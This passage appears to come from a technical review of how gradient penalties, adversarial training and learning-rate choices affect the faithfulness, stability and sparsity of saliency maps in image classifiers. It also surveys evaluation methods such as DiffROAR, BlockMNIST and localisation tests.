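The middle term is a gradient penalty with λ = σ². The last term is small when the model fits well and zero when the model is linear. Srinivas and colleagues note that for non-linear models the equivalence holds only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. With cross-entropy, the same calculation gives the penalty (σ²/2) Σₖ pₖ‖∇log pₖ‖², plus a term that is small when the model fits well.

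Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst one nearby:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights. The inner search usually takes a few steps that raise the loss, moving the image back inside the limit ε if it leaves. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If the loss is almost linear within the limit, the worst change points along the loss gradient and raises the loss by about ε‖∇ℓ‖. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. With a larger limit, the search also finds increases in the loss that can't be predicted from the gradient at x.

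Srinivas and Fleuret noticed the similarity and conjectured that score matching would have much the same results as adversarial training, but did not test this. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that robust networks generally have clearer maps, however they became robust. A linear score w·x with its decision boundary at zero shows why this is plausible. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has length |w·x|/‖w‖, which is also the length of the input's projection onto w. For inputs of a given size, a robust linear model must therefore have weights that resemble its inputs. The 2019 paper reports that non-linearity weakens this link in real networks. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* finds that the reverse also holds, and that training a classifier to have gradients that look meaningful to people makes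 it more robust.

### Which gradient the training penalises

"Gradient penalty" can refer to several penalties, and only some of them affect the part that all the logits share. The table gives the squared gradient length for several targets in the three-class example at (1, 1), before and after two shifts that leave the predictions unchanged.

| Target of the penalty | Original logits | 5x₂ added to each logit | 2x₁ subtracted from each logit |
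|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the first class | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All three probabilities, summed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| First logit | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| All three logits, summed | 5 | 90 | 9 |

Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients, but it leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged. Gradient penalties on the loss or the probabilities therefore don't constrain this shared function, and neither does training on noisy or adversarial inputs with the ordinary loss. Unless something else constrains it, a network trained in any of these ways can be very robust and still have misleading logit gradients.

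A penalty on the gradients of all the logits does constrain the shared part. The shift with the smallest penalty has ∇g = −(1/C) Σₖ ∇fₖ and centres the logits. In the example, it lowers the penalty from 5 to 3.33. Centring would help anyone who has only one logit to differentiate, because that logit's gradient would then depend only on the predictions, at least near the training images.

A penalty on only the correct class's logit is less useful. Subtracting the log-sum-exp from every logit turns each one into a log-probability, which is nearly flat wherever the model is confident. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore avoid most of the penalty without becoming less sensitive. Score matching penalises the gradient of the correct class's logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret's plain penalty presumably does too, although they give no separate formula for it.

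Srinivas and colleagues define f as the vector of class probabilities, so their penalty, as written, does not constrain the part of the logit gradients that all classes share. The penalty in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* applies to the log-probability of the correct class, so it does not constrain the shared part either. In networks trained with either penalty, any limit on the shared part has to come from something else, such as weight decay.

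### Gradients along and off the data surface

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Srinivas and colleagues treat that part as a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight change of lighting, lead to another realistic photograph and so stay on the surface. Most random changes only add noise and leave it. At any image, the gradient is the sum of a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it:

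∇f = ∇f_on + ∇f_off

They define two ratios. The first measures off-manifold robustness by comparing the effect of noise u_off, from which they have removed the part along the surface, with the effect of the full noise u:

ρ₁ = E (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / E (f(x + u) − f(x))²

The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

They prove that the two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise as its size goes to zero. For tiny noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is ∇f·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖². When the noise points off the surface, only ∇f_off contributes, so the average square is σ²‖∇f_off‖². Dividing one average by the other gives ρ₂. For larger noise, the result also requires that the surface does not bend much.

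The theorem holds for any single output, so the choice of output still matters. Suppose the data near (1, 1) in the three-class example vary only along x₁. The log-probability gradient of the first class is (0.670, −0.245), and about 12% of its squared length lies off the surface. The share is zero for the gradient of the first logit. Adding 5x₂ to every logit raises the logit's share to 86%, although the predictions are as robust as before.

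### Why a uniform penalty removes mostly the unneeded part

Since the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits into λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖². The training images all lie on the surface, and the classifier needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. Reducing ∇f_off therefore doesn't raise the classification loss, but reducing ∇f_on eventually does.

A linear model ax₁ + bx₂ makes the argument concrete. Suppose every training input has x₂ = 0, the target equals x₁, and x₁² averages 1. The error is (a − 1)² and the penalty is λ(a² + b²). The best value of a is 1/(1 + λ), and the best value of b is zero for any positive λ. Without a penalty, b keeps its random starting value for ever because the training data never reveal its effect. With one, gradient descent shrinks b by a factor exp(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At t =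 10, the results are roughly as follows:

| λ | Needed weight a | Share of the unneeded weight b that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0% |

A moderate gradient penalty removes nearly all the input sensitivity the model doesn't need and keeps most of the sensitivity it does need. A very strong penalty also removes the sensitivity the model needs.

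The argument does not really depend on the surface. A background that varies from photograph to photograph lies along the surface, but if it has no connection with the label, the classifier gains nothing from responding to it, and the penalty removes that sensitivity too. Srinivas and colleagues separate the signal (the parts of an image that help to identify the class) from the distractor (the rest). They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow only the signal. Their proof uses the log-probability gradient of a classifier that knows each class's true density:

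∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to every class's density, so it cancels in the class log-probabilities, but it would not cancel in a logit equal to log p(x | i). In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, the gradient of the first class's log-probability at (0.5, 1) is about (0.48, 0). Its x₂ component is correctly zero, unlike that of the logit gradient.

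Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training of a deep network has this effect. Their evidence is mainly experimental.

### From weak to excessive robustness

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, noisy inputs, adversarial training and a penalty on how much noise changes the output. They ran each method at many strengths, with ten random seeds. To estimate the surface, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. They measured how much the networks' outputs changed after random changes of a fixed size along the surface and off it.

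For the second measurement, they compared the network's input gradients with the score function of the data, which they estimated with a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the score is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They treated the gradient and the score as images and measured their similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations the two images produce in another image classifier and agrees well with human judgements.

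All the training methods gave much the same pattern as their strength increased:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

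"Bayes-aligned" refers to the best possible classifier, which should also be sensitive to changes along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues advise against making a network more robust than that classifier. Nobody can measure this limit directly on photographs, but a sharp fall in accuracy suggests that training has passed it.

Among adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had released, similarity to the score again rose with robustness. In networks trained for the study on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, the strongest adversarial training lowered both accuracy and similarity.

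Most of a network's gradient can lie off the surface even when the network has low sensitivity to changes off it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the estimated surface accounts for 128 directions, leaving 2,944 off it. A random change of fixed length spreads across all the directions available to it, so if changes of the same length along and off the surface have equal effects, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the surface. For that share to fall to half, changes along the surface would need to have nearly five times the effect. By this estimate, the share is even higher for ordinary networks, which responded more to changes off the surface than along it.

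A smaller experiment tested the distinction between signal and distractor more directly. Each image contained a handwritten digit with the letter "A" above or below it. The letter was the same in every image, so it carried no information about the label. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence because it comes from the networks' outputs rather than from how a heat map looks.

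### What similarity to the score can show

Srinivas and colleagues computed all gradients from the logits, before softmax. For ImageNet, they used the logit of the predicted class. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with a diffusion model that had no class information.

This sum is an odd choice. They relate it to the density of images of any class, but in the density reading of a classifier, the gradient of that log-density is Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, which weights each class by its probability. With ten classes, the unweighted sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, and the mean logit has no effect on the predictions. In the three-class example at (1, 1), the unweighted sum is (2, 1) and the weighted one is (1.330, 0.245). Adding 5x₂ to every logit changes the unweighted sum to (2, 16).

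Their conclusion does not depend on this choice, because they saw no qualitative difference with a single logit and a class-conditional diffusion model. Under plain gradient descent, the weights behind the mean logit are mostly left over from the random initialisation. If the mean logit's gradient still resembles the data, the resemblance probably comes from features that all classes share and has little to do with how the network chooses between them.

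An attribution map can closely match the data's score function without being faithful to the classifier. A map copied from the diffusion model would match it perfectly without using the classifier at all. Srinivas and colleagues use the score function only as a substitute for the gradients of the best possible classifier, because nobody has that classifier. By their theorem, those gradients follow only the signal, whereas the score function also reflects irrelevant background.

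### Curvature and manipulated images

A gradient's stability depends on the function's curvature, which the gradient's size and direction do not determine. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the function curves sharply, a tiny change to the image can greatly alter the attribution map without changing the prediction.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for such changes to 512 ImageNet photographs. They limited the change to each pixel, kept the predicted class fixed and maximised the difference between the logit maps before and after. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Even after random changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still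 in the top 1,000. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate of the three methods they tested.

They blame high dimensionality and illustrate it with a score g(w·x), where g is non-linear. Changing every pixel by ε, with signs matching those of w, increases w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its entries all have the same magnitude, that sum is √D for D inputs, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. But the gradient of this score is always a multiple of w, so a map scaled to a fixed total would not change. For the pattern to change, the network needs at least two units with different weights.

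Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a chosen target. Their search minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h its map and g the network's output. With VGG-16, an almost invisible change gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001.

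They also proved a bound on how much the gradient's direction can change between images that give the same network output. These images form a surface perpendicular to the gradient. As an image moves along this surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled. Networks with ReLU units have sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), rounds off the kinks and makes the bound proportional to β.

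Dombrowski and colleagues recommend replacing ReLU with softplus only when computing the attribution map. This undid their manipulations and took one backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs. However, the map then describes a different function from the original network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* made this replacement in a trained ResNet-50, with softplus's β set to 1. The maps hardly changed under attack, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

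Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the explanation method, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images. Conversely, adding 5x₂ to every logit makes the logit map wrong but, if anything, more stable, because the term is linear and adds no curvature.

The curvature in Dombrowski and colleagues' bound is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, and a gradient penalty does not directly limit it. If training shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the second derivatives, the curvature rises and the map's direction becomes easier to change. The penalty does suppress rapid ripples, because they have steep slopes. The ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) from the earlier example has an average squared slope of 50, far more than the first logit's original squared gradient of 4.

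### Steadier maps from a larger learning rate

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) reports that training with a larger learning rate can make gradient maps much more stable. Its explanation starts with how gradient descent behaves near a minimum. If the curvature there is a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. Training diverges if ηa exceeds 2, so SGD can settle only in minima with curvature below 2/η. That limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for 0.5.

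This curvature is measured with respect to the weights, but a heat map uses the gradient with respect to the input. The first layer connects the two because it multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If v is the derivative of the output with respect to Wx, the derivative with respect to W has length ‖v‖‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖‖v‖. A network that is insensitive to changes in its first-layer weights is therefore also insensitive to changes in its input, unless those weights are large. The paper uses a version of this bound that covers every layer.

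The experiments used log-probability gradients, which are unaffected by adding the same shift to every logit. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each of 500 images, an attack searched for the small change to the image that turned the gradient map the furthest. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

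| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
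| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. The gradient penalty achieved the best accuracy but made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate barely slowed training. Using the same large rate for every layer made the transformer's training unstable, so its last layer used a rate ten times smaller than the other layers.

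The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the large learning rate. For ResNet-50, the large rate was 0.5, while the ordinary network and all the alternatives used 0.005. The small rate was meant to let every method train reliably, but many practitioners already train such networks at around 0.1, so they may get much of the benefit. The experiments also did not combine the gradient penalty with a higher rate. Adversarial training was extremely mild, changing the image by at most 0.0001, while the attack on the maps could make changes of size 1.

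Results on smaller images were less consistent. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18. The large learning rate made Integrated Gradients slightly less stable, raising its sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.14. The gradient penalty made plain gradients considerably less stable, raising their sensitivity to 0.57, possibly because it shrank the gradients more than the second derivatives, which made the gradients' direction easier to change.

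### Does ordinary training already penalise gradients?

Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that SGD might contain a hidden gradient penalty, which would explain why ordinary networks have structured gradients. They cite a result by Barrett and Dherin, but it concerns gradients with respect to the weights, so the conjecture needed a link to the inputs. The 2026 paper provides that link and finds that raising the learning rate on Imagenette reduced both the size and the sensitivity of the input gradients.

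The paper's proof supports the conjecture more directly than its emphasis on curvature suggests. It approximates the input curvature by a term that, for squared error, consists only of squared input gradients, and leaves out the second derivatives of the logits, which determine how quickly a logit's gradient changes direction. The proof therefore limits the size of the gradients, as an explicit gradient penalty would.

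The proof applies only to SGD close to convergence, not to Adam or other adaptive optimisers. It assumes that a certain ratio of signal strength to sensitivity within the network does not fall as the learning rate rises. The paper's only test of this assumption used a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where the ratio rose. The result is a trend in averages, so one network trained at a higher learning rate could still have larger gradients than another trained at a lower rate.

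Even if the hidden penalty is real, it is probably too weak to explain the structure of ordinary gradients by itself. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, networks with little or no added regularisation fell in the weak regime, and their gradients were mostly off the data surface and had little similarity to the score. Ordinary training may shrink the gradients without bringing them close to the data surface.

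The hidden penalty cannot act directly on the shared part of the logits either, because it arises from the curvature of the loss. It can still affect the shared part indirectly, because that part depends on the same features h(x) as the differences between classes. If training makes those features less sensitive to noise, the shared part becomes less noisy too. A logit map from such a network may therefore look cleaner even though much of it is still irrelevant to the prediction.

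## Do specially trained models give more faithful gradients?

Adversarially trained networks do much better than ordinary ones on some tests of whether their gradients highlight the pixels that matter. Whether score matching or a direct gradient penalty has the same effect is far less certain, because hardly anyone has tested the gradients of networks trained in these ways. Shah and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on real photographs and on artificial images in which the relevant part is known.

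### Keeping only the top or the bottom pixels

The remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues deletes the highest-ranked pixels. It doesn't check whether those pixels carry more information than the lowest-ranked ones, which is what readers of a gradient map assume. Shah and colleagues built a measure called DiffROAR to make that comparison:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient.
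2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

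A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means a new network can predict the label better from the lowest-ranked pixels than from the highest-ranked ones.

The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on photographs of house numbers and small pictures of clothing, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. With ordinary training, the scores were positive for house numbers and close to those of a random ranking for clothing. For both ResNets, they were negative when k was below about 40%.

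The adversarially trained networks scored above zero at every level below 100%, and their scores rose with the size of the attacks used in training. For one network trained on house numbers, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. At k = 20%, ordinary versions of three other architectures (DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11) scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15. Replacing the deleted pixels with noise instead of zeros did not change the results, and neither did changing the new networks' training settings.

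The arrangement of the pixels may explain part of this difference. Song and colleagues showed that scattered pixels preserve much more of an image than the same number in one block. If an ordinary network's largest gradients cluster on the object and its smallest ones spread over the whole image, the bottom-ranked pixels could preserve more of the scene than the top-ranked ones. That might explain why a gradient ranking can do worse than a random one.

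The arrangement of the surviving pixels could also make the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more faithful than they are. The largest gradients in these networks often trace outlines, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal an object's shape whatever their values. Filling the gaps with noise doesn't rule this out, because a new network can learn to tell the noise from the original pixels. Training a network on the positions alone, with every surviving pixel set to the same value, would measure the effect.

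Shah and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The measure assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, and it is uninformative when every pixel carries the same information. Because of the first limit, they repeated the comparison on images where they already knew which parts were informative.

### BlockMNIST

Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a line pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is in the top block in half of the images.

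Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. A map of what determined the class should therefore highlight only the digit. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, but those of the ordinary networks also highlighted the pattern.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They hypothesise that a gradient map for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. They also found evidence that poor gradients are not left over from the random initialisation. On their four standard datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before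 training and uncorrelated with them.

The leak also appeared with more elaborate methods: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation all highlighted the pattern in ordinary networks. Occlusion, which covers small squares of the image and records how the output changes, did too. It uses no gradients, so the leak cannot be just an artefact of differentiation. The networks' scores probably change when the pattern's block changes, even though the predicted class rarely does.

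### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data. Each input has d blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half for each input, contains the signal y·u, where y is the class (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains random noise of length at most η.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

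- The noise is small, with η below 1/(10d).
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is infinitely wide.
- Gradient descent converges. By an earlier result, it then reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest value of y·f(x) over the data as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size.

Under these assumptions, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same length on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. The gradient therefore shows where signals can occur, but not where the signal is in a given example. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches this classifier if several have the same margin. In practice, networks with 10,000 hidden units gave the predicted pattern.

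The simplest case has ten numbers and no noise. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. For these inputs, the classifier in the proof is proportional to a plain sum:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the others, wherever the signal is.

This gradient correctly measures sensitivity. If the third number is +1, changing the first from 0 to −1 would cancel it and leave the classifier undecided. But the map is wrong about which number produced the prediction, since four of the five it highlights played no part. Samek and colleagues drew this distinction for derivatives in general. Gradient times input identifies the right number here because the empty positions contain zeros. In BlockMNIST the irrelevant block contains a pattern instead, so multiplying by the input does not remove the leak.

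Leakage probably doesn't fully explain the negative DiffROAR scores. If a tester in the ten-number example keeps only the top-ranked number and breaks ties at random, the signal survives in a fifth of the examples, which allows an accuracy of about 60%. Keeping only the bottom-ranked number allows 50%, so the score is positive. If the signal can appear anywhere, as in BlockMNIST, leakage should push the score towards zero but not below it. Something else, perhaps the arrangement of the pixels, probably makes the scores negative.

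### A better target does not stop the leak

Leakage has a different cause from the shift problem. The gradient leaks even in the theorem's network, where the predictions determine the logit because there is only one output.

The tests on photographs support the same conclusion. When Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by loss gradients, which the shift does not affect, the ordinary ResNets still had negative scores for k below about 30%. The negative range was somewhat narrower than with logit gradients, so the choice between loss and logit gradients may have mattered a little. A large difference would have been surprising, since these networks were trained by SGD with weight decay, which tends to remove the part that all the logits share.

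The two problems therefore have to be addressed separately. Using the log-odds or a logit difference removes the shared part but leaves the leak. Adversarial training can reduce the leak, but the usual loss doesn't constrain the shared part, so someone with an adversarially trained softmax classifier still has reason to use the log-odds or a logit difference instead of a single logit.

### How adversarial training can stop it

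The ten-number example shows why adversarial training might help. Suppose that the third number is +1 and an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used in their experiment. Lowering all five relevant numbers reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the plain sum gives the wrong class. A network has to ignore small values to resist this attack. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier proportional to

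f(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1)]

where i runs over the first five positions. Each position now has no effect until its value passes 1/3 in either direction. After the same attack, the third position contributes 0.95 and each of the other four contributes −0.05. The total is 0.75, and the class is still correct. At the original input, the units for the empty positions are switched off, so the gradient is zero there and highlights only the signal.

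They do not prove the conjecture, and its formula fails in at least one case they intend it to cover. They state it for attack limits close to 0.5, but with a limit of 0.45 the formula gives 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which is the wrong class, while a network with its thresholds raised to 0.45 would still be correct. The general mechanism is more plausible, because most hidden units in the network they trained had negative biases, which such thresholds require.

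If this is how it works, adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Both gradients are correct, because the original sum is sensitive to the empty positions and the new classifier ignores small changes there. The new classifier's gradient is more useful because the positions it is sensitive to are now the ones its prediction comes from.

### Sparser maps are not necessarily better

Adversarial training often produces sparse saliency maps, with a few large values and many close to zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the usual attack's constraint, which lets each pixel change by up to ε. Such an attack raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in the loss gradient. Training against it therefore penalises that sum, known as the L1 norm, and L1 penalties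 favour sparse solutions.

Their proof covers two-class networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the network and dataset grow and ε shrinks, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger attack limits also gave smaller L1 norms and sparser gradients. Attacks that instead limited the total squared change did not increase sparsity.

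For example, suppose a linear model has to reproduce the first of two pixels, and the second is always 0.9 times the first. Penalizing the L1 norm of the weights gives weights of 1 and 0, while penalizing their squared length gives about 0.55 and 0.50. Each gradient is correct for its own model, so the sparser one is no more faithful. Sparsity also can't have produced the positive DiffROAR scores, since networks trained with either kind of attack had them.

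Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, measured both sparsity and DiffROAR. They designed attacks that correspond to different penalties on the gradient and used them to train EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette. Of these penalties, the group norm penalises patches of pixels together, and the elastic net combines the L1 norm with the squared L2 norm. The DiffROAR scores are averages over nine values of k, from 10% to 90%, with three training runs for each.

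| Training | DiffROAR | Sparsity (Gini index) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 46.53% | 89.04% |
| L1 norm, strength 0.01 | 2.95 | 56.73% | 90.46% |
| L1 norm, strength 0.05 | 2.12 | 62.04% | 84.13% |
| L1 norm, strength 0.10 | 1.97 | 65.53% | 78.85% |
| Group norm, strength 0.10 | 2.57 | 50.07% | 86.83% |
| Group norm, strength 1.00 | 0.40 | 52.70% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, best setting | 3.24 | 57.35% | 87.67% |

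A mild L1 penalty improved all three figures. Strengthening the penalty made the maps sparser, but their DiffROAR score fell almost to the level of ordinary training and accuracy dropped by about ten points. With the strongest group norm, the score fell well below that level. The largest gain was only about 1.4 points, and the published table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

Gong and colleagues also used artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguish the classes and which only show where the object is. When they counted only the distinguishing pixels as correct, the L1 penalty raised the share of highlighted pixels that were correct from 16% to 31%, and the share of correct pixels that were highlighted from 44% to 65%. When they also required the map to show the object's location, the penalty slightly lowered both figures, so whether it helps depends on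 what a correct map should contain.

Researchers can also make a map sparser or smoother after training, but this takes it further from the network's gradient. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, making a map sparse after training reduced its score on a removal test by more than 82%. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) finds that smoothing explanations also makes them less faithful to the original network. Changing the training avoids this loss of faithfulness because the plain gradient remains the explanation.

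### Three ways to train on three datasets

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports less favourable results for adversarial training. The paper compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's early feature maps. For each dataset, it evaluates the saliency maps on 1,000 test images that all three networks classify correctly.

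The removal score is the average fall in accuracy when the most important pixels are replaced with estimates from their neighbours, without retraining the model, so higher is better. The instability score is the largest ratio, among nearby images, of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, so lower is better. The sparsity and instability figures are for plain gradients of the predicted class's logit.

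| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Instability | Removal score, plain gradient | Removal score, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Clothing, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
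| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets. Removal scores improved on two of them for Integrated Gradients but hardly changed for plain gradients, with one small gain, one small loss and one tie. The paper's claim that adversarially trained networks typically have more faithful maps is therefore somewhat too strong for plain gradients.

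These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains Shah and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. DiffROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels are informative to a new network, while the removal score uses the network that produced the map. Comparing removal scores between networks has the same confound as Srinivas and Fleuret's tests, but here it disadvantages the robust networks, so their scores may understate the quality of their maps.

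The paper concludes from its instability scores that adversarial training makes explanations less stable relative to the output, but it also finds that the maps change less when noise is added to the image. These findings can both be true because adversarial training also makes the logits less sensitive. If it halves the change in the map and cuts the change in the logits to a quarter, the instability score doubles even though the map is steadier. The score also puts sparse maps at a disadvantage because it measures change relative to the original values, many of which are close to zero.

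The loss of accuracy, which is easier to interpret, was about ten points on two datasets and more than 25 on Imagenette (from 96.3% to 70.8%). Such a large loss isn't inevitable. Gong and colleagues' mildest L1 training slightly raised accuracy on Imagenette, and Lunk and colleagues found that training with small attack limits on CIFAR-10 made gradients sparser while keeping accuracy comparable to ordinary training.

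People's ratings of the maps improved much more than the removal scores did. In the paper's study, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating rose from 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training to 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. The students rated plain-gradient maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 images, where the corresponding removal scores changed by at most 0.04. The ratings are good evidence that the maps became more plausible, but little evidence that they became more faithful.

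### Better localisation

Another common way to judge specially trained models is to check whether their maps highlight a region that experts have marked. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue that this does not measure faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an extra term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for changing in the same way as the image when it is flipped or cropped. The tumour outlines were not used to train either version.

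| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point of the map lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total intensity in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

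The maps agreed better with the tumour outlines, but the three tests of faithfulness gave different results. The insertion score, which averages the predicted class's probability as pixels are restored in order of importance, improved by rising 0.05. The deletion score, which averages that probability as pixels are removed in the same order, also rose by 0.05, but a higher deletion score is worse. The difference between the two scores stayed at 0.37. The second network may have been more confident about incomplete images, with no change in how well its maps ranked the pixels. All these changes are within the variation between the five groups of patients that served in turn as test data.

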